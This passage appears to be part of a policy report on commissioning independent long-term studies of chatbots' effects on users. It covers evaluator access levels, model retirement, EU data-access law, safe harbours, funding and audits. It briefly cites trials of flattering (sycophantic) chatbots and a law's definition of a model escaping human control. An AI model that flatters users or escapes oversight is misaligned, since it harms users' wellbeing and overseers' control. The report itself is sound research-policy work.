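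| Natural experiment | Launch dates in each region | Total use by place and date | Nobody, if registers record the outcome |
| Simulated users | A pinned version | Real conversations to imitate | Nobody |
| Forum monitoring | None | Public posts | Nobody |
| First estimate of how common a harm is | None | A random sample of conversations, or all of them | Some users or relatives, to judge severity |
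| Experiment inside a product | Two versions running side by side | Totals for each group | The developer's own users |

### Levels of access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. Evaluators with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its replies, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them view and change the model's internal computations.

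The information covers training data, the released product's settings, the developer's own test results, and safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

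| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Adds tool settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
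| AL3 | White-box | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

They consider AL2 within developers' reach today. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The scheme is for tests of dangerous capabilities, and much of it does not help in studies of people. No ethics committee should let researchers give participants a model without safety training. Access to the system prompt is essential, because a developer can change a chatbot's manner overnight by rewriting it. White-box access matters when researchers want to adjust one trait precisely. Kirk and colleagues did this in their British trial by altering a model's internal activations, and repeating it on a closed model would require AL3.

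None of the levels requires the model to stay the same. Charnock and colleagues say "stable external access" matters for repeating an evaluation, but they don't include it in the levels. A 12-month study lasts 13 times as long as twenty business days (four weeks).

Evaluators now also have to negotiate with companies for some grey-box access that they used to get without asking. OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs either. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API, which outside software uses to send requests to its models, stopped accepting the settings that control how varied replies are.

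### Keeping the same model for a year

Developers usually offer fixed versions of their models through the API, while the models in their own apps change much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model will stay in the API until April 2027. A year-long study of ChatGPT as people normally use it will therefore almost certainly span several models, but researchers who build their own chat app on the API can keep the same model for longer.

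| Company | Notice before retirement | How long a recent model lasted in the API | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for main models, 3 for specialised ones, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months | The standard API rejects them |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months | They return an error |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to more than three months in 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks | For this model, a newer one answers |

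Google's practice poses the greatest risk to a study. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A research team's software would have kept working while its participants talked to a different model. An error message would be much better because the team would notice it. Google's cloud service may be safer, since *Model versions* lists a retirement date for each model and says that requests after that date typically fail.

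Notice periods can also be shorter than promised. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told customers that GPT-4o would leave the API on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice instead of the six promised for a main model. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat the flattery trial by Ibrahim and colleagues on the model they used, or rerun GPT-4o as the baseline for *DelusionEval*, unless OpenAI makes an exception. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down.

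Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model a date before which the company doesn't expect to retire it, usually a year after release. The latest is 9 November 2027, so none of the dates covers a 12-month study starting in January 2027. Even a 12-month study that begins on the day of release would usually have no spare time for slow recruitment. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models "for ongoing and comparative studies".

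Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. With the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, the company could run the model again, but it doesn't promise to do so for researchers. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, is an exception and remains available to paying users.

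Researchers who can't get a developer to promise to keep a model available can download an open-weight model and keep it for as long as they like. This gives them complete control over the model, but they can't study the product that people use. Even if a developer keeps the model fixed, changes to the system prompt, memory feature or safeguards during a study may alter participants' experience, so the study also needs a dated log of those changes.

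### Four ways to get records of use

The easiest records to get are the developer's own published summaries, such as OpenAI's estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users. These can draw on every conversation, which no outsider can match. But the developer chooses what to measure, how to define it and when to publish, and may never publish an update.

In the second route, outsiders set the question and the analysis runs inside the company. Anthropic's Clio system can do this without anyone reading individual chats. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. An outside team could, for example, ask for a weekly count of conversations about loneliness. It should also ask for the error rates of the model doing the sorting and for permission to check a sample, because otherwise it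 would be endorsing the developer's figures without checking them.

Users can also donate their conversations. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so researchers don't need the developer's permission. A participant requests the file, removes anything too private, and uploads the rest. This is the only route that can easily link someone's chats to their survey answers. The file can include chats from before the study began, but it may lack deleted conversations.

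People choose whether to donate their conversations, so some kinds of user may be overrepresented. Suppose a fifth of users are heavy users, and 40 percent of them donate, compared with 16 percent of everyone else. Heavy users would then make up 38 percent of donors, almost twice their true share. If every participant has reported their use in a survey, researchers can correct for this by giving heavy users less weight, but they can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how embarrassing the conversations were.

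The fourth route is a legal right of access, which until recently did not reach chatbots.

### Article 40 and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. These duties start in January 2027, so nobody has yet tested what researchers can obtain under them.

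Article 40 of the act offers researchers two kinds of access. One, under Article 40(12), covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. This will yield little from ChatGPT, where conversations are private. It may be more useful for Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day. There, it gives forum studies such as the one by Dai and colleagues a legal basis for collecting public posts.

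Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public. They apply as follows:

1. They choose a question about a systemic risk in the EU, or about how well the company is reducing one. European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being among these risks, so a study of dependence could qualify.
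2. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company is established. For ChatGPT this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. They show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need what they are asking for. They also disclose their funding and commit to publishing the results free of charge.
4. If the regulator approves, the company has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.

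It is unclear whether this covers ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people experience ChatGPT as a chat. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. OpenAI may well dispute that, so a study that depends on chat records should have another source ready.

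Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. But the article covers only data, so it doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment, keep an old model available or invite its users to take a survey.

### Recruiting users

Researchers can recruit participants from the public without involving the developer. They can then follow participants' ordinary chatbot use or give them a chat app built on a developer's API. With their own app, researchers can randomly assign participants to versions and record every message. Ibrahim and colleagues needed this control for their neutral chatbot because they edited GPT-4o's replies before participants saw them. But people may treat a research app differently from the chatbot they already use, with its memory of their past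 conversations.

Developers can recruit participants from their own users. If a developer invites a random sample, researchers can compare those who accept with those who don't, at least on how much they use the product. Developers are unlikely to have trouble recruiting enough people. If one invited user in 20 joins and half of those stay for a year, a developer has to invite about 63,000 people per group to end up with the 1,570 needed to detect a standardised effect of 0.1, and 63,000 is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

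Only the developer can run an experiment inside the product, but an outside team can add outcomes that matter more than the ratings and usage measured in an ordinary A/B test. It can also publish the analysis plan before the developer sees any results. The outside team should randomly assign users to groups itself, or at least check that the groups were similar at the start. Otherwise the developer could put its most satisfied users in the group it wants to do well.

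Accepting a product's terms is not informed consent to research on depression. If the study includes questionnaires or links participants to private records, researchers need to give them a separate explanation and let them leave the study without losing their accounts.

### Terms of service and safe harbour

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or collecting output automatically, and safety testers often need to do both. A panel study in which people use a chatbot as usual faces little risk, but a team that opens dozens of accounts to pose as suicidal teenagers could lose every account mid-study or be threatened with legal action.

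A company can remove this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security flaws, and the California report on frontier AI policy recommends extending them to third-party AI evaluation. Evaluators need protection from both lawsuits and bans, because a company that can't sue them may still close their accounts.

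The broadest commitment of this kind by AI developers is in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the AI Act. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not:

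- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully
- deliberately endanger public safety
- use their findings as a threat
- ignore the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this promise, and Meta declined to sign. The promise appears among the rules for evaluators a company has accepted, so people who test a model uninvited shouldn't assume it protects them and should get written permission first.

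### What the EU code gives evaluators

Before releasing a model, signatories to the code must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give "an adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

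Free access could save long studies a lot of money. But it covers only the model, not its users or their records. It also applies only to versions on the market, so a company could still retire a model during a study. The code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A team studying loneliness would have to persuade the company that loneliness counts as a systemic risk.

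### The Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its power to demand access took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The detailed rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), came into force eight days later.

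These rules go much further than the code. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and can ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. It can demand any level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also order the developer to switch off logging, so that the company can't see which tests the evaluators run and adjust the model to pass them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

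Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed these powers in the draft but asked for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings. The final rules require neither. The Commission sets a deadline for providing access in each case, but the rules don't limit how long access can last. The Commission could try to keep a model available for a year, though that would stretch a power intended for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. The rules cover models, not users, so they can't substitute for Article 40.

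Few evaluators will benefit directly, because the Commission chooses who works for it. But a regulator that commissions a study can obtain access that no university could negotiate.

### Why developers restrict access

Privacy is the most serious reason to restrict access to records, and the simplest way to protect it is to collect less data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also recommends secure enclaves and differential privacy. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where approved code can analyse data without showing it to the people who wrote the code.

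In this form of differential privacy, the random noise goes into a total and not into each person's data. Adding or removing one person can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most

e^ε

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. When researchers count people, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is 14 people. A count of 5,000 barely changes, but a count of 10 becomes useless. The method therefore suits totals from a large product much better than rare harms in a small study.

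Security is a stronger objection to deep model access than to user studies. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and a model without safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access through an API so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. They also suggest using accounts that expire, recording everything each evaluator does, and giving no more access than the task requires. Most long-term studies don't need these measures, because participants can use the same model as the public.

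Trade secrets can leak through documents, conversation, or evaluators who work for several companies in turn. Non-disclosure agreements, redaction and supervised reading rooms reduce the risk. An agreement should list what is secret, because a company could use a vague one to suppress an embarrassing result. Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but considered them unfeasible in early 2025. METR's six days at OpenAI in 2026 show that on-site evaluations are now possible, at least after a serious incident.

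The cost of providing access is harder to address with technology. Staff have to supervise outsiders, and an old model occupies computers that could run a new one. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person and standard terms, which would at least shorten the negotiations. A commissioner can also offer to pay for the computing, which should cost little for a few thousand participants compared with running the product.

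### A model access request for a 12-month study

Developers will rarely grant everything a team wants at once, so the team should know its alternatives before it asks. If the developer won't invite its users, the team can recruit from the public. If it won't share records, participants can donate theirs. If it won't keep a model available, the team can use an open-weight one. There is no good alternative to the right to publish, and a team that can't get it should turn down the agreement.

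The request below is for a trial to test whether a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes people lonelier or more dependent. Its numbers are based on the sample size calculated above, and a lawyer should adapt the wording.

1. **Purpose.** The study will compare adults who use the chatbot with memory switched on and adults who use it with memory switched off, for 12 months each.
2. **Model.** The developer will provide both groups with the same dated version of the model for 14 months, which allows two months for enrolment. It will keep the system prompt and other features the same. If the version becomes unavailable, requests will fail and not go to another model.
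3. **Urgent changes.** The developer may fix a serious safety problem immediately. It will make the same change for both groups at the same time and tell the researchers within one working day.
4. **Information.** Before enrolment, the developer will share the system prompt, a list of safeguards and a description of how memory works. It will then keep a dated log of every change.
5. **People.** The developer will invite a random sample of about 126,000 adult users, of whom the researchers expect about 6,300 to join. The researchers will obtain consent and assign participants to groups at random.
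6. **Records.** For each participant who agrees, the developer will provide the daily number of messages, minutes of use and model version. It will not provide the text of conversations. It will also report, as totals only, how much the people who declined the invitation use the product.
7. **Confidentiality.** The developer will not see anyone's survey answers. Named researchers will analyse the usage records on a secure system that logs their work, and their accounts will expire when the analysis ends.
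8. **Safe harbour.** The developer will not sue, ban or otherwise penalise researchers or participants for activities in the agreed plan. It will not train models on study conversations without the participants' permission.
9. **Publication.** The developer will receive the report 30 business days before publication. It may ask the researchers to remove personal data or the trade secrets listed in the agreement, but it may not change, delay or block the findings.
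10. **Replication.** The developer will keep the model's weights and the study's settings for at least five years, and will run the model again for any qualified team that wants to check the results.

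## Commissioning the work and keeping it independent

Whoever commissions an evaluation has to decide what to ask, who investigates, who pays and who controls publication. Any of these decisions can compromise the evaluation's independence. For example, a university team that takes no company money still depends on the company if the company can veto the paper.

| Route | Sets the question | Picks the evaluator | Pays | Controls publication |
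|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with an academic partner | Both together | The developer, by choosing its partner | Usually the developer, at least in part | Whoever the contract names |
| Government institute | The institute, or researchers who apply for its grants | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute for its own studies, usually the researchers for grants |
| Public procurement | The agency that writes the tender | The agency, after a competition | Taxpayers | Usually the agency |
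| Pooled industry fund | The fund | The fund | Developers together | The fund's rules |
| Foundation | Researchers, within the foundation's priorities | The foundation | Donors | Usually the researchers |
| Audit under a law or pledge | The law or pledge | The developer | The developer | The developer, within any limits the law sets |

### Developers with academic partners

The four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI took the first route. Seven of the eleven people who wrote the paper (Fang and colleagues) worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. The two organizations' joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, says the MIT team ran the trial and OpenAI did a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. It mentions ethics approval, preregistration and several limitations, but not who paid for the trial, who chose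 the comparison groups or whether OpenAI could have stopped publication.

None of this shows that OpenAI influenced the results, and the company published an unflattering link between heavy use and worse outcomes. The researchers may also have had good reasons for leaving out a chatbot-free group, though a cautious company would also prefer to leave it out. A commissioner should ask for a published statement of who made each decision like this.

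Partnerships like this exist because developers have data that outsiders can't get. OpenAI found that emotional conversations were rare overall and concentrated in a small group of users, so their effects might not show up in averages across all users. An outside team would struggle to find that group without the company's help.

Outside testers usually have less freedom to publish than academics might expect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its contracts with teams that assess models before release. These teams must submit anything they want to publish to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and others. It offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

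One of the excerpts exempts non-commercial research from the duty of confidentiality if it is based on a version of the technology that the public can already use. Most long-term impact studies fit that description, so a team negotiating with OpenAI should ask for this clause.

### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

The closest precedent for a large study that depends on a company's cooperation is a set of experiments that outside academics and Meta researchers ran on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For example, some users deactivated their accounts, while others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The first four of about 17 planned papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

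The academics took unusual care over their independence. Meta paid for the research, but they accepted no money from the company. They had the final say on the study design and the interpretation of the results, and they hired their own press team. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's official observer. He attended 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

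In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Wagner calls the work trustworthy but doesn't recommend the project as a model for others. He concluded that the academics had "independence by permission" because Meta could refuse them at several points. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) instead credits them with "full operational and intellectual independence". The two descriptions differ mainly about what would have happened if Meta had been less willing.

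Wagner's account shows where a company can steer a study without touching the results:

- **Data.** The academics never held the raw data and had to rely on Meta's staff to run analyses. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers answered precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.
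- **Choice of experiment.** Meta let the academics switch existing features on or off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarisation.
- **Order of publication.** Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and these were the papers that they expected to show the smallest effects. Experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, so the advice may have been innocent. Either way, many of the first headlines suited Meta.
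- **Public statements.** Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented the papers as further evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both objected to Clegg's interpretation.

Columbia Journalism Review nevertheless reported, citing Wagner and several of the researchers, that Meta supplied virtually all the data they requested.

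A more serious problem emerged later with one of the 2023 papers, which had found that Facebook's algorithm was not a major driver of misinformation during the election. A later article in *Science* disputes this finding, according to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*. The team behind the article says that Meta had temporarily introduced a stricter news algorithm during the study, and that the original researchers did not account for the change.

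If the critics are right, random assignment still made the comparison between groups fair, but the study compared a time-ordered feed with an emergency version of the algorithm, and readers took the result to be about the normal one. A chatbot study could mislead readers in the same way if a developer strengthened its safeguards for a few months and then relaxed them. The developer's log of changes should therefore also cover the version the comparison group uses.

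A company may also not renew its permission. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that there was no similar partnership for the 2024 election. Wagner notes that the academics' refusal of company money also had a drawback, because they needed other funds for assistants and publicity. Many researchers, especially outside rich countries, couldn't afford to work on those terms and need funding from someone other than the company.

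### Public money and foundations

Britain's AI Security Institute both runs studies and funds them. Its researchers took part in the British trial of warm and cold models, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* was led by a researcher who received a grant from the institute. A government institute can employ a team for years, which suits long studies. But it may hesitate to embarrass developers whose voluntary cooperation it needs, and a new government can change its priorities. Grants make the findings somewhat more independent of the government, if the researchers can publish without its approval.

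Funding for such work is usually mixed, as the acknowledgements in the sycophancy paper show. Other members of the team had support from British and American research agencies and from two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. One member worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, whose model the trial tested, and the lead researcher had recently been under contract to Google DeepMind. The team declares no financial interest in the results, which reflect poorly on the industry, and has published its anonymised data and code so that others can check the results. AI companies employ so many of the relevant experts that a commissioner who excludes everyone connected to them may have few people left to hire. It's more practical to require full disclosure and exclude only people with a current financial stake in the company under study.

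In public procurement, an agency describes the work it wants and chooses among bidders. The European Commission has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety. A tender works well for a long-term impact study, because the agency can specify the question, sample size and length in advance, but it works badly for an emerging-risk evaluation, because the agency can't write a specification for a harm that hasn't appeared yet. For that, an agency could keep a team on call and assign it questions as warning signs appear. The agency also needs to settle who owns the report, because it may be free to withhold a report it owns.

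Foundations can often move faster than governments and can fund an initial investigation of a risk signal within weeks. They are less suited to studies that need two or three years of secure funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes philanthropic support for independent assessors as unpredictable and insufficient. Researchers should also ask whether a foundation's donors hold shares in AI companies.

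### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They cite the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. An assessor paid by a fund has less reason to please the company it assesses, because that company can't withhold the next contract.

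Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of top companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, which gives:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They base their estimate of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on this, and compare it to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. The contributions would rise automatically as companies spend more on AI.

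An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules and change companies after a set period, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

The calculation has two weaknesses. The range of $19 billion to $100 billion seems to cover all of a company's capital spending, while the levy would apply only to the part spent on general-purpose AI, so contributions could be smaller than calculated. More importantly, some leading developers rent much of their computing power. Rent is generally a running cost, not capital spending, so these companies might pay little even if their products have hundreds of millions of users. A levy on all spending on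 computing, whether bought or rented, would be fairer.

Companies could also refuse to join, or leave after an unwelcome finding. Multi-year commitments paid in advance would help, but a legal duty to contribute would be more reliable. Illinois's new AI safety law already lets the state charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A legislature could fund research the same way.

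No single company could punish an assessor paid from an industry fund, but the fund's members might all prefer that nobody study certain subjects. Emotional dependence is an obvious example, because every company that sells a consumer chatbot benefits when people keep using it. The fund could reduce this risk by reserving part of its budget for questions chosen by a panel with no industry members.

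The proposal would also need changes before it could support long-term impact studies. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors should have a record in red-teaming, which would exclude most psychologists and economists who know how to follow 4,000 people for a year. Their rule on changing assessors could break up a panel halfway through a study, so the fund should apply it only between studies. Money alone doesn't give anyone access to a developer's models, records or users, so members should have to accept standard access terms when they join.

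With those changes, a compulsory pooled fund would probably be the best way to pay for long-term impact studies. It would provide steady money, and no single developer would control the choice of evaluator. Until such a fund exists, the nearest substitute is a government grant or tender, with the developer providing access but no money.

### Whether audits reach these harms

Governments and companies have recently promised a great deal of outside auditing, but most of the auditors won't check whether chatbots harm people over time.

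| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Long-term impacts | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work | Not mentioned | Only if the company's own monitoring covers them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | No | Only within its definition of catastrophic risk |
| Frontier AI auditing proposal | A company's claims, systems and practices | Partly | Partly |
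| Frontier Model Forum's assessments | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | No | Only new model behaviour that testers happen to find |

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The external auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

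The auditor therefore examines whatever the company has chosen to control. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems. It introduces the first three with the phrase "areas like", so a company could add controls for emotional dependence and have the auditor check them, but nothing requires it to.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The next few weeks are therefore a good time to ask each company whether its standards will cover harm to users.

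Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from January 2028. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law, which deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks by a poorly supervised model, or a model that escapes human control.

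Harm that builds up across many users falls outside this definition. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would almost certainly not count, because no single incident caused them all. A million people becoming lonelier wouldn't count either.

The independence rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are more useful to a commissioner than the law's scope. In a version from before final passage, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must disclose conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to seek repeat business.

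European law comes closer to covering long-term harm. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT will soon be subject to the EU audits, so an auditor could ask what evidence OpenAI has about effects on users' mental well-being. The audit wouldn't itself be a long-term impact study, but it would create a reason to commission one.

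Cooley also warns companies that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential. That is a good reason to keep a long-term study separate from a compliance audit. Otherwise the company's lawyers may try to narrow the study's questions or restrict what the researchers can publish.

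In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader audit that would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. The last category includes many of the harms that long-term impact studies investigate.

Under the proposal, auditors verify a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. If a company has made no claims about addiction and no standard exists, an auditor would still have little to check. The proposal would work much better alongside a published commitment, such as a promise to measure dependence among a random sample of users every year. An auditor could then confirm that the company had done the study properly and reported all the results.

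Brundage and colleagues recognise that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so they want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also call for "cooling-off" periods when people move between auditors and AI companies, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and might gain from more auditing, though that doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

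The Frontier Model Forum describes how its member companies use outside assessors, who may confirm the developer's own tests, apply different methods or supply missing expertise. All three support decisions about whether a model has crossed a threshold for severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, and whether its safeguards are adequate. The Forum's account expressly excludes broader auditing.

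Assessors who choose their own methods may discover unexpected model behaviour, so their work could produce a signal for an emerging-risk evaluation. But it includes no follow-up of users, and developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply the assessors can look. A commissioner can't treat such an assessment as evidence that a product is safe to use for months.

### Contract terms that protect a study

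The access request set out earlier binds the developer. The evaluator also needs a contract with whoever is paying, and if the developer pays, that contract needs even more care. These terms would prevent most of the problems described above:

1. The evaluator will preregister the study. The plan will name the person who made the final decision on the main outcome and on the comparison groups, and the payer can't change it afterwards.
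2. The evaluator may publish the results whatever they are, and will publish the main outcome no later than any other result. This prevents either side from releasing the most reassuring papers first.
3. The payer will have the same limited right of review as the developer in the access request, with no power to approve or reject the report. Either may point out errors. The evaluator will publish a list of the changes they requested, without revealing any protected information.
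4. The evaluator will hold its own copy of the survey data and analysis code for at least five years after publication. It will delete names and contact details as soon as it no longer needs them, and will share anonymised data where participants have agreed.
5. The payer will pay when the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as enrolment, the six-month survey and the final report. No payment, bonus or future contract will depend on the findings.
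6. The payer will place the money for the whole study in a separate account before recruitment starts. It can end the study early only for misconduct or on the advice of the independent safety monitor.
7. The payer and the developer will make no public statement about the results before the evaluator publishes them. Each side will write its own statements, and the developer's executives will see the results no earlier than its reviewers do.

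The fifth term is easy to get because OpenAI's contracts already rule out payment that depends on a study's results. The third will probably be the hardest because it removes the approval that OpenAI now requires for pre-release work. If a developer insists on approval, the team should do the study without the developer's help.

An emerging-risk evaluation needs a looser contract, because nobody can preregister the search for an unknown harm. The commissioner can pay for a team's time and require a report every three months, including a list of the signals the team decided not to pursue. Once the team has defined a harm and is ready to measure it, the terms above can apply in full.

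### An illustrative budget

Suppose a commissioner wants a 12-month trial that can detect a standardised effect of 0.1, with a quarter of participants dropping out. By the earlier calculation, it needs about 4,190 recruits across two groups. If each person completes one survey at the start and one a month for a year, and earns $5 for each, the payments come to

4,190 × 13 × $5 = $272,350

Five dollars for a 20-minute survey is $15 an hour. The total is an upper limit, because people who leave early complete fewer surveys. If they leave at a steady rate through the year, payments will be closer to $238,000, and the commissioner could spend the difference on a bonus for people who finish.

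Staff will usually cost much more than participants. The other figures below are assumptions, and salaries vary widely between countries.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey payments | 4,190 people, 13 surveys, $5 each | $272,350 |
| Research staff | Three people for two years at $130,000 a year each | $780,000 |
| Independent monitor and clinician | 50 days at $1,000 | $50,000 |
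| Secure storage and archive | Seven years | $50,000 |
| Reserve | 15 percent of the above | About $173,000 |
| **Total** | | **About $1.33 million** |

A trial in which researchers build their own chat app would also have to pay for programming and for use of the model.

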